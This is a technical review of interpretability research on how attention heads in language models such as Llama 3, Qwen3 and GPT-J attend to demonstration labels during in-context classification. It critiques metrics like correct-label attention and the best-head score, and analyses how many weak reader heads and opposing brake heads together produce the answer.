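The spreads in Kawata and Suzuki's table suggest that head 0 attends to same-tag tokens in about half the examples and ignores them in the rest, although its mean looks indifferent and they describe it as nearly symmetric. The table lists a standard deviation over examples of 4.00 for heads 2 and 3, the same as the mean. But these heads put practically all their attention on same-tag tokens in every example, so their average weight per token can hardly vary. The values would make sense if the column contained root mean squares, the square root of the average squared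 weight. Head 0 has a mean of 1.96 and a value of 2.80 in that column. Both fit a head that gives all its attention to same-tag tokens in 49% of the examples and none in the other 51%, since $0.49 \times 4.00 = 1.96$ and $\sqrt{0.49} \times 4.00 = 2.80$.

A head that always attends to one particular tag would behave like this, because the query has that tag about half the time. If head 0 is such a head, it is as extreme as the other three on every example and looks symmetric only after averaging.

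Kawata and Suzuki call this toy regression task a minimal sanity check. It shows that ordinary training can produce opposed heads, even in a layer with just four heads, but it is not evidence of how common they are in language models.

### The best head on each prompt

An average over 64 heads can hide a single good one. An alternative is to report the best head, and Cho and colleagues plot a curve for this. According to the caption, the curve shows the head with the most correct attention, which could mean one fixed head per layer. In the appendix, however, they take the highest CLA in the layer for each prompt and then average these maxima. The chosen head can therefore differ between prompts, and choosing it requires knowing the query's true label.

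The highest of many noisy values is large even when no head favors correct or wrong labels. Suppose the CLAs of 64 such heads are independent and normally distributed around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a prompt with two correct and two wrong labels, random variation in the label logits with a standard deviation of 0.4 is enough to cause this scatter. The expected maximum of 64 normal values is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-head score would be about 0.73, the same as the CLA of a head with a real logit advantage of 1.

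The bias grows with the number of heads:

| Indifferent heads to choose from | Expected best-head score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 0.73 |
| 5,120 (all heads of Llama 3 70B) | 0.87 |

A model with more heads per layer would have a higher curve for this reason alone. Heads in a real layer all read the same residual stream, so they aren't independent, and this should reduce the bias. If every pair of heads had a correlation of 0.5, the expected score for 64 heads would be 0.67.

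More prompts don't help, because the choice of head comes before the averaging. Over 512 prompts the average would still be 0.73, only with a smaller margin of error. Reversing the order makes a big difference. If a researcher first averages each head's CLA over 512 prompts and then picks the highest, the standard deviation shrinks to $0.1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.0044, and the best of the 64 indifferent heads gets 0.51. (This assumes that the scatter is independent from prompt to prompt.)

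Heads that always favor one label can also bias the best-head score, as random scatter does. Suppose every prompt has two demonstrations of each class. One head always gives 80% of its label attention to "positive", and another always gives 80% to "negative". The first head has a CLA of 0.8 when the query is positive, and the second has a CLA of 0.8 when the query is negative. The best-head score is therefore 0.8 on every prompt, although neither head's attention depends on the query. Head 0 in the experiment with tags seems to favor one label in this way.

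Fixed positions could have an even larger effect. If four heads each attend only to a different one of the four label tokens, then on every prompt that contains the correct label, at least one of them has a CLA of 1. Real models probably have some preference for position. Cho and colleagues compared the vectors at the colons after different texts and found them more similar when the colons were close together in the prompt. They infer that this similarity leads labels near the query to receive more attention.

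The remedy is to choose the head on one set of prompts and test it on another. With 512 prompts per dataset, a researcher could use 256 to find the head with the highest average CLA in each layer and report that head's average on the other 256. For heads that tend to attend to neither label more than the other, the expected result is 0.5, however many there are to choose from. The head that always attends more to "positive" also gets 0.5 if half of the test queries are negative. Cho and colleagues take this precaution elsewhere in the study, where they train a simple classifier on 256 held-out samples before testing it on the model's vectors.

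Measuring a single fixed head can understate what a layer does if different heads handle different kinds of text. A researcher who suspects this can choose several heads and a rule for when to use each, as long as the rule doesn't depend on the test query's true label.

Another quick check, which needs no extra prompts, is to report the lowest CLA in the layer next to the highest. With two balanced classes, 64 indifferent heads would have an expected maximum of 0.73 and an expected minimum of 0.27. The two fixed heads in the earlier example would give 0.8 and 0.2. If some heads in the layer really find the correct label, the maximum should be further from 0.5 than the minimum, unless equally strong heads favour the wrong label.

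Cho and colleagues take the contrast between the low average across heads and the considerable correctness of the best heads as evidence that only a minority of heads retrieve the right labels. They may well be right, but random variation among heads that don't favor the right labels would also separate the two curves. Their counts of how often each head passes the threshold for a correct induction head are less exposed to this problem, because a head is unlikely to pass on most prompts of a dataset by luck. However, a head that splits its attention evenly can still pass the threshold.

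### Prompts that fix the score in advance

Every head has a CLA of 0 when no demonstration has the correct label, which is true of 48% of the TREC prompts, but the model can still answer correctly. In one example from Cho and colleagues, three demonstrations give the professions of well-known people, none of them an athlete, and the query is "Michael Jordan". Llama 3 70B gave the first token of "Athlete" a probability of 0.89 without demonstrations and 1.00 with them. In the layer they examined, most of the attention went to the first token of the prompt and very little to the labels. For the query "Geoffrey Hinton", with a researcher among the demonstrations, the same layer showed clear attention to labels, so an average label mass over both kinds of prompt would not show how much attention the labels get in either.

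Such prompts are much harder on the six datasets. Llama 3 8B answered 33.43% of them correctly, compared with 68.55% of unfiltered prompts. But CLA assigns zero to all of the harder prompts, including the third that the model answered correctly.

Conversely, when all four demonstrations have the correct label, CLA is 1 for every head. With two balanced classes, this happens in 6% of prompts, and another 6% contain no correct label, so about one score in eight does not depend on the heads.

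To see what this does to an average, take a hypothetical head with a logit advantage $D$ of 2.2 on every prompt. Its CLA is 0.9 when two of the four labels are correct. If the classes are equally common and the four demonstrations are random, its average CLA would be:

| Dataset | Chance level | Head with $D = 2.2$ | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and MR (two classes) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
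| Financial Phrasebank (three) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| AGNews (four) | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| SST-5 (five) | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| TREC (six) | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Average of the six datasets | 0.325 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The head does the same thing on every dataset, but its score on TREC is half its score on SST-2. No head could average above 0.74, so an average of 0.63 is better than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. The same maximum applies to the best-head curve if the average includes prompts without a correct label.

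Researchers can avoid the problem by putting the same number of demonstrations of each class in every prompt, which makes the chance level constant within a dataset. For TREC, this takes at least six demonstrations. They can also drop the prompts without a correct label, as long as they recompute the chance level and limit their conclusions to prompts that have one. Or they can convert each CLA to the logit advantage $D$ and average that. The hypothetical head would then get 2.2 on every dataset. $D$ is defined only for prompts with at least one correct and one wrong label, so this would leave 88% of the prompts for SST-2 and 52% for TREC.

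Averaging over datasets also makes specialised heads hard to see. Cho and colleagues found that the sets of correct induction heads for different datasets only partly overlap, and concluded that some heads are specific to a task. Suppose a head has a $D$ of 2.2 on TREC and no preference on the other five datasets. Its average over all six would be 0.37, barely above the chance level of 0.325, even though it is as selective on TREC as the head in the table.

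### Which average answers which question

| Question | Suitable number |
|---|---|
| Does a typical head in the layer favour the correct labels? | Mean of the heads' CLAs, together with their spread |
| Of all the attention the layer gives to labels, how much goes to the correct ones? | CLA of the mean attention |
| Do the labels receive much attention at all? | Label mass of each head, or its mean and median |
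| Does the layer contain a head that reliably favours the correct labels? | CLA of a head chosen on other prompts |
| Is a head equally selective on different datasets? | Average logit advantage for each dataset |

The table omits the best-head score that chooses a new head for each prompt because a high value has too many possible causes. A low value is more useful because the score is biased upward. If it stays near the chance level, the layer probably has no head that favours the correct labels on those prompts. A low mean of ratios doesn't support that conclusion, since the layer with one strong head and 63 weak ones has a mean of only 0.506.

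## How much attention do label tokens receive in trained models?

Uniform attention would give the four label tokens in the example prompt a total of 0.04 of the attention. In trained models, most heads give label tokens very little attention, but some give them more than half, and one head in a Qwen model gives them 0.89.

### Attention maps of GPT-J

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads (16 in each of 28 layers). They placed labelled examples before film reviews from SST-2 and recorded how each head distributed its attention from the last token of the prompt. Because reviews differ in length, the labels fall at different positions in different prompts. To align them, they rescaled the attention over each review to 30 positions, then averaged the maps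 over all prompts.

The averaged map has three bright areas. Most of the attention is on the last few tokens of the query, especially in the first three layers. The first few tokens of the prompt also get a lot, as expected of an attention sink. The third area is the label tokens of the demonstrations. This finding interested Han and colleagues because they had argued that a model could classify by taking a weighted average of the labels it has seen, with more weight on the examples that resemble the query.

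The map shows where attention is concentrated, but not how much each part of the prompt receives. It uses colours instead of numbers, and stretching a ten-token review to 30 positions triples the review's area on the map. The map also averages over positive and negative queries, so the label at a given position is correct in some prompts and wrong in others.

In a separate test, Han and colleagues checked whether heads attend more to demonstrations that resemble the query. They counted two texts as similar if the model, given each text alone, predicted similar next tokens. Some heads in the middle layers attended more to similar demonstrations, but the correlations were not high.

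### Counts of heads in Llama 3 and Falcon

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues counted the attention heads that give label tokens at least five times the attention they would receive if it were spread uniformly. In Llama 3 70B, the number of these heads per layer rises to a single peak and then falls. The peak comes after the layers in which label tokens take up the content of their reviews. Layer 31 of 80 has the most heads that also pass the threshold for correct labels.

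On the conference poster for *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit*, the vertical axis of this plot has marks up to 30 heads. Each layer has 64 heads, so even at the peak only about half can pass. The band of layers is less distinct in the other three models, Llama 3 8B and the two Falcon models, where the stages of the computation overlap. Cho and colleagues think that a deep model with few heads per layer, like Llama 3 70B, keeps the stages further apart.

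More than half of the heads that pass the first threshold fail the one for correct labels. Some fail because the prompt contains no correct label, which is true of about 26% of prompts when classes are balanced. If heads pass the first threshold equally often on all prompts, these prompts account for about 26 percentage points of the failures. The remaining failures, at least 24 points, come from heads that give the correct labels less than an even share.

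Cho and colleagues plot CLA curves for the head average, which is low, and for the best head, which is higher, but they don't list the values. The poster does give a "correct rate" for two heads in layer 31, 0.95 for head 32 and 0.00 for head 9. It doesn't define this rate, which is probably the share of SST-2 prompts on which the head passes the threshold for correct labels. About 6% of those prompts contain no correct label, so if this reading is right, head 32 passes on practically every prompt that contains one.

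The poster also lists how far the sets of correct heads overlap between datasets. The values range from 0.55 to 0.83, with the highest for SST-2 and MR, which both sort film reviews into positive and negative. SST-5, which grades film reviews in five steps, overlaps more with TREC, a set of questions (0.75), than with SST-2 (0.59). Missing labels may explain much of this pattern, which would be odd if the heads specialised by topic. Even if the same heads passed for every prompt that contains the correct label, the overlap between SST-5 and SST-2 would be only 0.77, because the correct label is missing from 41% of the SST-5 prompts and 6% of the SST-2 prompts. For SST-5 and TREC it would be 0.93. Part of the apparent specialisation therefore comes from the number of classes.

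Attention to correct labels can develop well before a model can use it. Cho and colleagues studied published training checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B, an open model. Heads that attended strongly to correct labels appeared within the first 10,000 training steps, but the model could not classify SST-2 reviews from examples until about step 50,000.

### Shares in three smaller models

The preprint *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports shares of attention for individual heads in three base models, which have not been further trained as chat assistants: Qwen3-4B (1,152 heads), SmolLM3-3B (576) and Llama-3.2-3B (672).

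Their prompts have one short sentence per line, followed by an arrow and a label. The arrow after the query is the answer position. Most labels are arbitrary, such as "foo" for sentences about food and "bar" for praise of a film, so the model can't know from training which one is right. The main measurements use twelve demonstrations, divided equally among two, three, four or six classes.

In Qwen, Gao and Gao found 140 heads that put at least 0.03 of their attention on label tokens. They recorded attention only at chosen layers, so heads in other layers may also qualify. The threshold is low enough that a head with uniform attention can pass it. In one of their three-class prompts, 12 of the 121 tokens are labels, so such a head would put 0.10 of its attention on them. Cho and colleagues' threshold for the same prompt would be 0.50. A head that Gao and Gao count as attending to labels can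 therefore put much less attention on them than a head that Cho and colleagues exclude.

With two classes, six of the twelve labels are correct, and the sharpest heads in Qwen put 0.6 to 0.8 of their attention on those six. With six classes, only two labels are correct, and these heads put a total of about 0.45 on those two. In a prompt of about 120 tokens, uniform attention would give the correct labels 0.05 with two classes and 0.017 with six. The more diffuse heads give them a few hundredths, which can be as little as the uniform share.

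A typical head that attends to labels is also not very selective. Gao and Gao estimate that a single head's logits favor correct labels over wrong ones by 0.2 to 0.4, which gives a CLA of 0.55 to 0.60 with two balanced classes. The sharpest heads must have a much higher CLA, because a head that puts 0.8 of its attention on the correct labels has at most 0.2 left for the wrong ones.

Position matters more than class for many of these heads. The attention logit rises by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first label in the prompt to the last, so the last label gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as an equally good match at the start. A wrong label just before the query can therefore get more attention than a correct one at the beginning.

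### What the other heads attend to

Most heads give label tokens little attention because they attend to other tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend on passages from four novels, excluding the attention sink. Half of the attention went to the current token, the eight tokens before it and two further bands of nearby tokens. In the 100-token example, the nearest label is 20 tokens before the answer position, so it falls outside those eight tokens. The measurements come from novels rather than classification prompts, but the model uses the same heads for both.

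Heads that help with classification may attend mainly to the query. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes task-recognition heads, which identify the possible labels, from task-learning heads, which help to choose the right one. On an SST-2 prompt, the top task-recognition head attended to the demonstration labels, while the top task-learning head attended mostly to the query text.

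Gao and Gao found a similar division of labour in Qwen. They switched off heads one at a time to find any that they had missed, then looked at where some of these heads attend from the answer position:

| Heads (layer:head) | Main target | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 19:11 | Label tokens | 0.89 |
| 22:22, 22:23, 24:13, 24:23 | Label tokens | 0.48–0.61 |
| 6:20 | Text of the query | 0.97 |
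| 7:31, 20:5, 23:25 | Text of the query | 0.59–0.79 |
| 8:23 | Arrows after the demonstration texts | 0.97 |
| 27:12 | Arrows after the demonstration texts | 0.55 |

In SmolLM3, the same search found four more heads that put 0.29 to 0.44 of their attention on labels and seven that put 0.34 to 0.74 on the query text. Label shares were also high when the labels were ordinary words such as "animal" and "food" instead of invented ones. A search in Qwen with these labels found further heads, and the four with the largest effects put 0.4 to 0.7 of their attention on the labels that matched the answer.

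### A formula for the attention on correct labels

Even a head that gives clearly more attention to correct labels than to wrong ones may give the correct labels little attention overall, because its attention is divided among all the tokens in the prompt. Gao and Gao express this as a formula, which follows from the softmax if we group the positions into correct labels, wrong labels, the sink and all remaining tokens.

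The labels enter as they do in the formula for CLA. If we set the logit of the wrong labels to zero, they contribute $n^-$ to the denominator, and the correct labels contribute $n^+ e^D$. The sink has a logit $s$ and contributes $e^s$. We write $R$ for the combined contribution of all other tokens. The correct labels' share of the total is

$$\text{correct-label mass} = \frac{n^+ e^D}{n^+ e^D + n^- + R + e^s}$$

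The last two terms in the denominator are the ones that CLA leaves out.

Take an invented head with $D = 3$, $R = 16$ and $e^s = 30$. Each correct label contributes about 20, so six of them contribute 120.5. With six wrong labels, the denominator is $120.5 + 6 + 16 + 30 = 172.5$, and the correct-label mass is 0.70. The same head in other prompts would give:

| Prompt | Correct labels contribute | Wrong labels contribute | Correct-label mass | Share of the sink |
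|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 demonstrations, two classes | 120.5 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 12 demonstrations, six classes | 40.2 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 2 demonstrations, two classes | 20.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 18 demonstrations, two classes | 180.8 | 9 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

The first two rows are close to what Gao and Gao measured for the sharpest heads.

### Where the formula works and where it fails

The formula holds for any softmax if the labels in each group have equal logits. Experiments are needed to tell whether $D$, $R$ and $s$ stay the same for a head when the prompt changes. Gao and Gao fitted them for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations split evenly among two, three, four or six classes, which gives six, four, three or two correct labels respectively. The fit has only two free parameters per head, because $R$ and $e^s$ appear in the formula only as a sum.

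The fitted formula came within 0.1 of the measured correct-label mass for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. That margin is generous for a diffuse head, since a prediction of zero would also be within 0.1 of a true value of 0.04. Llama's median is more convincing, because half of its heads had a largest error of about 0.02 or less.

Next, they used each head's fitted constants to predict its attention in prompts with one demonstration per class, which they had left out of the fit. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama, and the predictions were within 0.1 for 69% of Qwen's heads and 83% of Llama's. This is better evidence that the formula describes how the heads behave, although the predictions for nearly a third of Qwen's heads were off by more than 0.1.

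The predictions failed with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao had defined success as a median error below 0.07, but the medians were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. The predictions overestimated attention to correct labels for more than 90% of the heads.

They looked for the reason and found that a head's total attention to the correct labels barely grows when a longer prompt contains more of them. Head 11 in layer 29 of Qwen gave 0.18 to six correct labels and 0.19 to nine. If the formula had matched this head's total at six labels, it would have predicted about 0.24 or 0.25 at nine. Because the total barely changed, the average per label fell from 0.030 to 0.021. Someone tracking one particular label as the prompt grows could wrongly conclude that the head attends less to labels overall.

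The sink's share is also nearly fixed. The sharpest Qwen heads gave the sink 0.34 to 0.36 for every number of correct labels and at both prompt lengths, and the sharpest Llama heads gave it 0.42 to 0.45. The formula, by contrast, makes the sink's share fall as correct labels are added, from 0.31 to 0.17 between the second and first rows of the table. It is therefore wrong about the sink even at twelve demonstrations, but the fit couldn't reveal this because it used only the attention on correct labels. (A head with 0.35 on the sink also can't have 0.8 on the correct labels, so the ranges for the "sharpest" heads must partly describe different heads.)

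If both totals stay the same while the number of correct labels rises from six to nine, each correct label's logit must fall by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.4, relative to the sink's. Gao and Gao have no explanation for this drop.

However, fixed totals can't explain the whole error. Going from twelve to eighteen demonstrations multiplies the number of correct labels by 1.5, which the formula predicts will raise a head's correct-label mass by at most 0.10, from about 0.45 to 0.55. If the real total had stayed the same and the fit at twelve had been exact, no prediction would have been more than 0.10 too high, but the median errors are larger. So for many heads, either the formula was already too high at twelve demonstrations, or the correct labels got less attention at eighteen. The second seems more likely in Llama, where the fit at twelve was close.

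### A signal that a label has repeated

The sink's share stays fixed only if some label occurs more than once. Gao and Gao found that models did much better at the task when labels repeated. The models gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. They could still retrieve a label that occurred once if other labels in the prompt repeated, so retrieval depended on the prompt as a whole.

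One experiment used pairs of four-demonstration prompts that differ only in the last two labels. One prompt in each pair uses two labels twice, for example "foo", "bar", "bar" and "foo". The other uses four different labels, such as "foo", "bar", "vex" and "baz". In Qwen, head 11 of layer 29 put 0.21 of its attention on the attention sink when labels repeated and 0.91 when they didn't.

Gao and Gao traced the difference through the model:

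1. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label token to earlier copies of the same token. This leaves a mark in the label token's residual stream if it is a repeat.
2. Heads in layers 20 to 23 attend evenly to all the labels from the answer position and collect these marks there. Together the marks form a signal along a single direction in the residual stream.
3. The signal changes the query vectors of heads that look up labels, so that they match the sink's key less well. The sink's logit falls, and attention moves to the labels.

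The last step was to add the signal artificially to prompts without repeated labels, at the strength it has in prompts with repeats. In three heads, the sink's logit fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 relative to the correct labels' logit. The largest drop makes the ratio of attention on the sink to attention on a correct label about 38 times smaller. Adding random vectors of the same size changed the logit difference by at most 0.2. In a related test, with the sixteen repeat-detecting heads switched off, adding the signal cut the sink's share of attention in head 11 of layer 29 from 0.91 to 0.37.

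The logit advantage of correct over wrong labels grew by only 0.34 to 0.48 in the same three heads. For a head with $D = 0.3$ and balanced classes, an increase of 0.4 would raise CLA from 0.57 to 0.67. The signal therefore mainly affects a head's total attention to labels.

The first step explains only part of the signal. Switching off the sixteen heads moved it about halfway from its value with repeated labels to its value without them, and Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from. Some of the signal might reflect whether the labels are consistent. In the example pair, the prompt with four different labels gives two different labels to sentences about food and two to praise of a film, so the two prompts differ in consistency as well as repetition.

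The effect of repeating labels varies in strength between models. When no label repeated, Qwen still answered with a label on 10% of the prompts, and Llama-3.2-3B did so on 67%. The larger Llama model that Cho and colleagues examined also attended clearly to the labels without repetition, in a prompt about professions with the query "Geoffrey Hinton". That is a single prompt, and its labels are familiar words, which may work differently from "foo" and "bar".

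Gao and Gao suggest that the signal develops because text without repeated labels often gives a model nothing reliable to copy. They tested this by training small transformers with 3.4 million parameters from scratch. When the labels in the prompt always helped to predict the answer, the signal did not appear in any of six training runs. They then changed the training data so that the answer was a random label absent from the demonstrations whenever the prompt had no repeated labels. In four of five runs, the model learned this version of the task, and all four of those models developed a signal that distinguished prompts with repeated labels from those without.

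## How can a model be accurate when most heads barely attend to the labels?

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Llama 3 70B labelled about 66% of the test texts correctly, twice the 32.5% expected from guessing, even though the average CLA of its heads was low. Cho and colleagues consider these results compatible because most heads put so little attention on the labels that how they divide it hardly matters. The average gives these heads full weight even though they have almost no influence on the answer.

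This explains why the nearly idle heads do little harm, but not where the correct answer comes from. A few strong heads could supply it, as Cho and colleagues believe, or many weak heads could together, if their outputs favor the same label. Part of the answer may also reach the last position without that position attending to the labels.

### How small preferences add up

The margin of a two-label answer is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. At a margin of 0 both labels are equally likely, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 2.7.

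Every head adds its output to the residual stream, so the heads' effects on the margin also add up, at least approximately. Call the effect per unit of attention the head's gain, $g_h$. A head with a gain of 2 would raise the margin by 2 nats if it put all its attention on correct labels, and lower it by 2 nats if it put all of it on wrong ones. With $c_h$ for the correct-label mass and $m_h$ for the label mass, the wrong labels get $m_h - c_h$, and

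$$\text{margin} \approx \sum_h g_h\,\big(c_h - (m_h - c_h)\big) = \sum_h g_h\, m_h\,(2\,\text{CLA}_h - 1)$$

The gain depends on the head's value vectors and on the matrix that maps its output back to the residual stream, so the attention scores don't measure it.

Suppose 90 heads each have a label mass of 0.05, a CLA of 0.575 and a gain of 2. Each gives the correct labels 0.0075 more attention than the wrong ones and so adds 0.015 nats, which is negligible. Together they add 1.35 nats, and the correct label has a 79% chance against the other. Here are some variations:

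| Heads | Label mass | CLA | Margin (nats) | Chance of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.05 | 0.575 | 1.35 | 79% |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.14 | 53% |
| 90 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0 | 50% |
| 90 | 0.05 | 0.425 | −1.35 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.900 | 0.96 | 72% |

The single strong head in the last row does as much as 64 of the weak ones.

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the sum. A model with a margin of 1.35 on every prompt would be right every time, even though it assigns the correct label a probability of only 79%.

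The usual scores would not distinguish these 90 heads. In the 100-token prompt, their label mass is just above the 0.04 that uniform attention would give and far below the 0.20 that Cho and colleagues require of an induction head. In a model with 1,152 heads, if all the others had a CLA of 0.5, the average CLA would be 0.506.

Real heads also make errors that vary from prompt to prompt. If each head's contribution were normally distributed with a mean of 0.015 nats and a standard deviation of 0.05, a single head would favour the correct label on 62% of prompts. The sum of 90 such heads would favour it on 99.8% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of heads, this falls to 82%, and with a correlation of 0.5 it falls to 66%, hardly better than one head. Having many weak heads is useful only if they don't all make the same errors, and heads that read the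 same residual stream probably share some of them.

### Removing heads one at a time and together

The 90-head example resembles what Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B using mostly invented labels. They call a head in the upper layers a reader if, from the answer position, it attends more to labels of the query's class than to other labels. They found about ninety readers, whose typical logit advantage of 0.2 to 0.4 nats corresponds to the CLA in the example.

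Other influences change a label's logit by about 0.5 nats, which is more than the advantage, but much of this variation averages out over six correct and six wrong labels. If the variation is independent from label to label, a head with an advantage of 0.3 would still favor the correct class on about 85% of prompts. Gao and Gao conclude that a single reader has enough information to tell the classes apart, but that its effect on the output is too weak.

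To measure the effect, the researchers replaced a head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes whatever is specific to the current prompt. They did this for single heads and for groups. The table gives the resulting change in margin on prompts with twelve demonstrations. It includes a second type of head, called brakes, which lower the probability of the most recent label in the prompt.

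| Heads removed | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| The reader with the largest effect | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads from the same layers | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| The brake with the largest effect | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads from the same layers | +0.22 | +0.12 |

In Qwen, removing the twenty label-reading heads lowered the margin by an average of 0.037 nats per head, a little more than twice the contribution of a head in the example. Their joint effect is large relative to the average margin on prompts of this kind, which was only about 0.7 nats. Selection bias can't explain this effect, since Gao and Gao chose the heads on one set of prompts and removed them on another.

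A search for single heads can easily miss such a group. In Llama, 271 of the 288 heads that Gao and Gao tested changed the margin by 0.03 nats or less when removed alone. The group effect is also less robust in this model. With six demonstrations instead of twelve, removing the twenty readers had no detectable effect.

Single heads aren't always this weak. In a survey of four Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts with ordinary words as labels, the largest reader accounted for 22% of the average margin in the smallest model and 15% in the largest. No single head determined the answer on its own in those cases.

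### Why so many heads?

Gao and Gao explain the large number of readers with an upper limit on how much one head can write. A head's direct contribution to the margin is what its output adds to the final logits without passing through any later component. They bound it by

$$|\text{contribution}_h| \le m_h \, \frac{\lVert W_h\,\Delta v \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}{\rho}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the difference between what the head can read from the two labels, and $W_h$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The vector $u$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the correct label's logit relative to the other's, and $\rho$ is the scale by which the model normalises the final vector. The fraction is therefore the largest gain the head could have. The head reaches this gain only if its output lies exactly along $u$, and it reaches the full bound only if, in addition, all its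 label attention falls on one of the two labels.

If no head can contribute more than $\beta$, a margin of $M$ requires at least $M/\beta$ heads. The largest direct contribution that Gao and Gao measured in Qwen was about 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats would require at least seven heads (1.3/0.2 = 6.5).

But seven is probably too high. In a detailed accounting of prompts with twelve demonstrations, the average margin was 0.68 nats, which four heads could supply. The figure of 1.33 nats is how far the margin moves when the query changes to the other class. A head can then go from +0.2 to −0.2, a change of 0.4, so four heads would again be enough, as Gao and Gao point out. In practice, 14 heads carried half of the change and 46 carried 80%. The minimum of four does little to explain why the model has ninety readers.

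The bound also covers only direct contributions, but the readers affect the answer mostly through later layers. Of the 0.68 nats, attention heads in the last six layers directly contributed 0.66, while heads in the nine layers with most of the readers directly contributed 0.14. The late feed-forward networks subtracted 0.11. The readers bring label information to the answer position, and later heads and feed-forward networks turn much of it into the answer. In the 90-head example, the gain of 2 nats would have to include these indirect effects.

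The bound also does not explain why trained heads write so little. The 0.2 nats figure measures what the heads in one model do, and larger weights would have raised it.

### Amplifying a few readers

If the only limitation of a single reader head is that its output is too weak, amplifying a few of these heads should be enough to replace the rest. Gao and Gao tested this by multiplying the outputs of three reader heads in Qwen.

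With rare words such as "zorp" and "quil" as labels, doubling the outputs of the three heads raised the margin by 0.40 nats. If the heads' contributions simply add up, this is what the three normally contribute, and quadrupling their outputs should add three times as much, or 1.20 nats. That would more than offset the 0.89 nats lost by removing the other seventeen readers, but quadrupling the remaining three recovered only 0.43. With labels such as "foo" and "bar", the same reasoning predicts a gain of 0.75 nats, enough to offset a loss of 0.50, but the margin recovered by just 0.06.

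Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack. Another explanation is possible, because amplifying a head also amplifies everything else it writes, and later layers may respond badly to vectors outside their usual range. Multiplying the three outputs by eight lowered the margin by 0.56 nats even with the other readers in place. Under either explanation, a reader's effect depends on the others. The sum over heads shows how weak preferences can produce a clear answer, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of a large change to the model.

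### Heads that push the other way

Removing the 24 brakes nearly triples Qwen's margin. The brakes lower the correct label's probability whenever it is the most recent label, and on average they make the model less confident in the right answer.

The brakes help when the order of the demonstrations changes. Readers attend more to recent labels, so without a correction the last demonstration would have too much influence. When Gao and Gao removed the brakes, the model's predictions shifted toward whichever label came last. Even with the brakes, reordering the demonstrations moved the margin by more than 1 nat on half of the prompts, although the average over prompts stayed the same.

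A higher average margin can therefore go with lower accuracy. Suppose that removing the brakes raises the average margin from 0.7 to 2.1 nats, but also adds 3 nats when the last label is correct and subtracts 3 when it is wrong. The margin would then be 5.1 on half of the prompts and −0.9 on the other half. A model that was right on every prompt would now be wrong on half of them, with three times the average margin. (The 3 nats are invented.)

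In the formula for the margin, a head that lowers the probability of the label it attends to has a negative gain. Such a head pushes the model towards the wrong answer when it attends mostly to correct labels, which gives it a high CLA, and helps when it attends mostly to wrong labels, which gives it a low CLA. Averaging CLA across heads with positive and negative gains mixes up these effects.

Some heads lower the margin, so the final margin is a fairly small difference between large opposing effects. In the survey of Qwen models, heads in the 4-billion-parameter model were removed one at a time. Removal lowered the margin for 89 heads, by 4.69 nats in total, and raised it for another 56, by 3.76 nats in total. These totals don't predict the effect of removing all the heads at once, but they show why the size of the margin is a poor guide to how strongly the heads affect it.

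Gao and Gao don't know how training produces the brakes. They expected fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen them, because a bias towards the last label reduces accuracy more on those prompts. After 400 training steps, the brakes were as strong as in a model fine-tuned on short prompts. The readers had changed instead, and removing them reduced accuracy about three times as much as before.

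### What the model already knows

A model learns during pretraining to associate "funny" with "positive". When a prompt uses ordinary words as labels, such associations can make the right answer more likely even without any attention to the demonstration labels.

Accuracy without demonstrations gives a rough idea of how well a model can classify when it has no demonstration labels to attend to. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Llama 3 8B reached 50.65% on the six datasets with no demonstrations and 68.55% with four. Guessing would give 32.5%, so the model had about half of its advantage over guessing without any demonstrations. For Falcon 7B the figures were 60.99% and 65.27%, so the share was nearly 90%. The comparison favours the model without demonstrations, because it only has to choose among the permitted labels, not work out what they are.

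Gao and Gao separated the influence of the demonstrations from that of the label words' meanings by writing each prompt twice, once with suitable labels, such as "animal" and "food", and once with the two words exchanged throughout. The correct answer always agrees with the demonstrations, so in the exchanged version it goes against the meaning of the words. In Qwen3-4B, the average margin was 5.40 nats with the natural labels and 0.35 with the exchanged ones.

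Let $R$ be the part of the margin that depends on the demonstrations and $P$ the part that depends on the meaning of the words. With natural labels the two parts add, so $R + P = 5.40$. With exchanged labels they oppose each other, so $R - P = 0.35$. Solving these gives $R = 2.87$ and $P = 2.52$. Almost half of the margin with natural labels would therefore have favoured the same word regardless of the demonstrations. That share was 51% in the smallest Qwen model and 42% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

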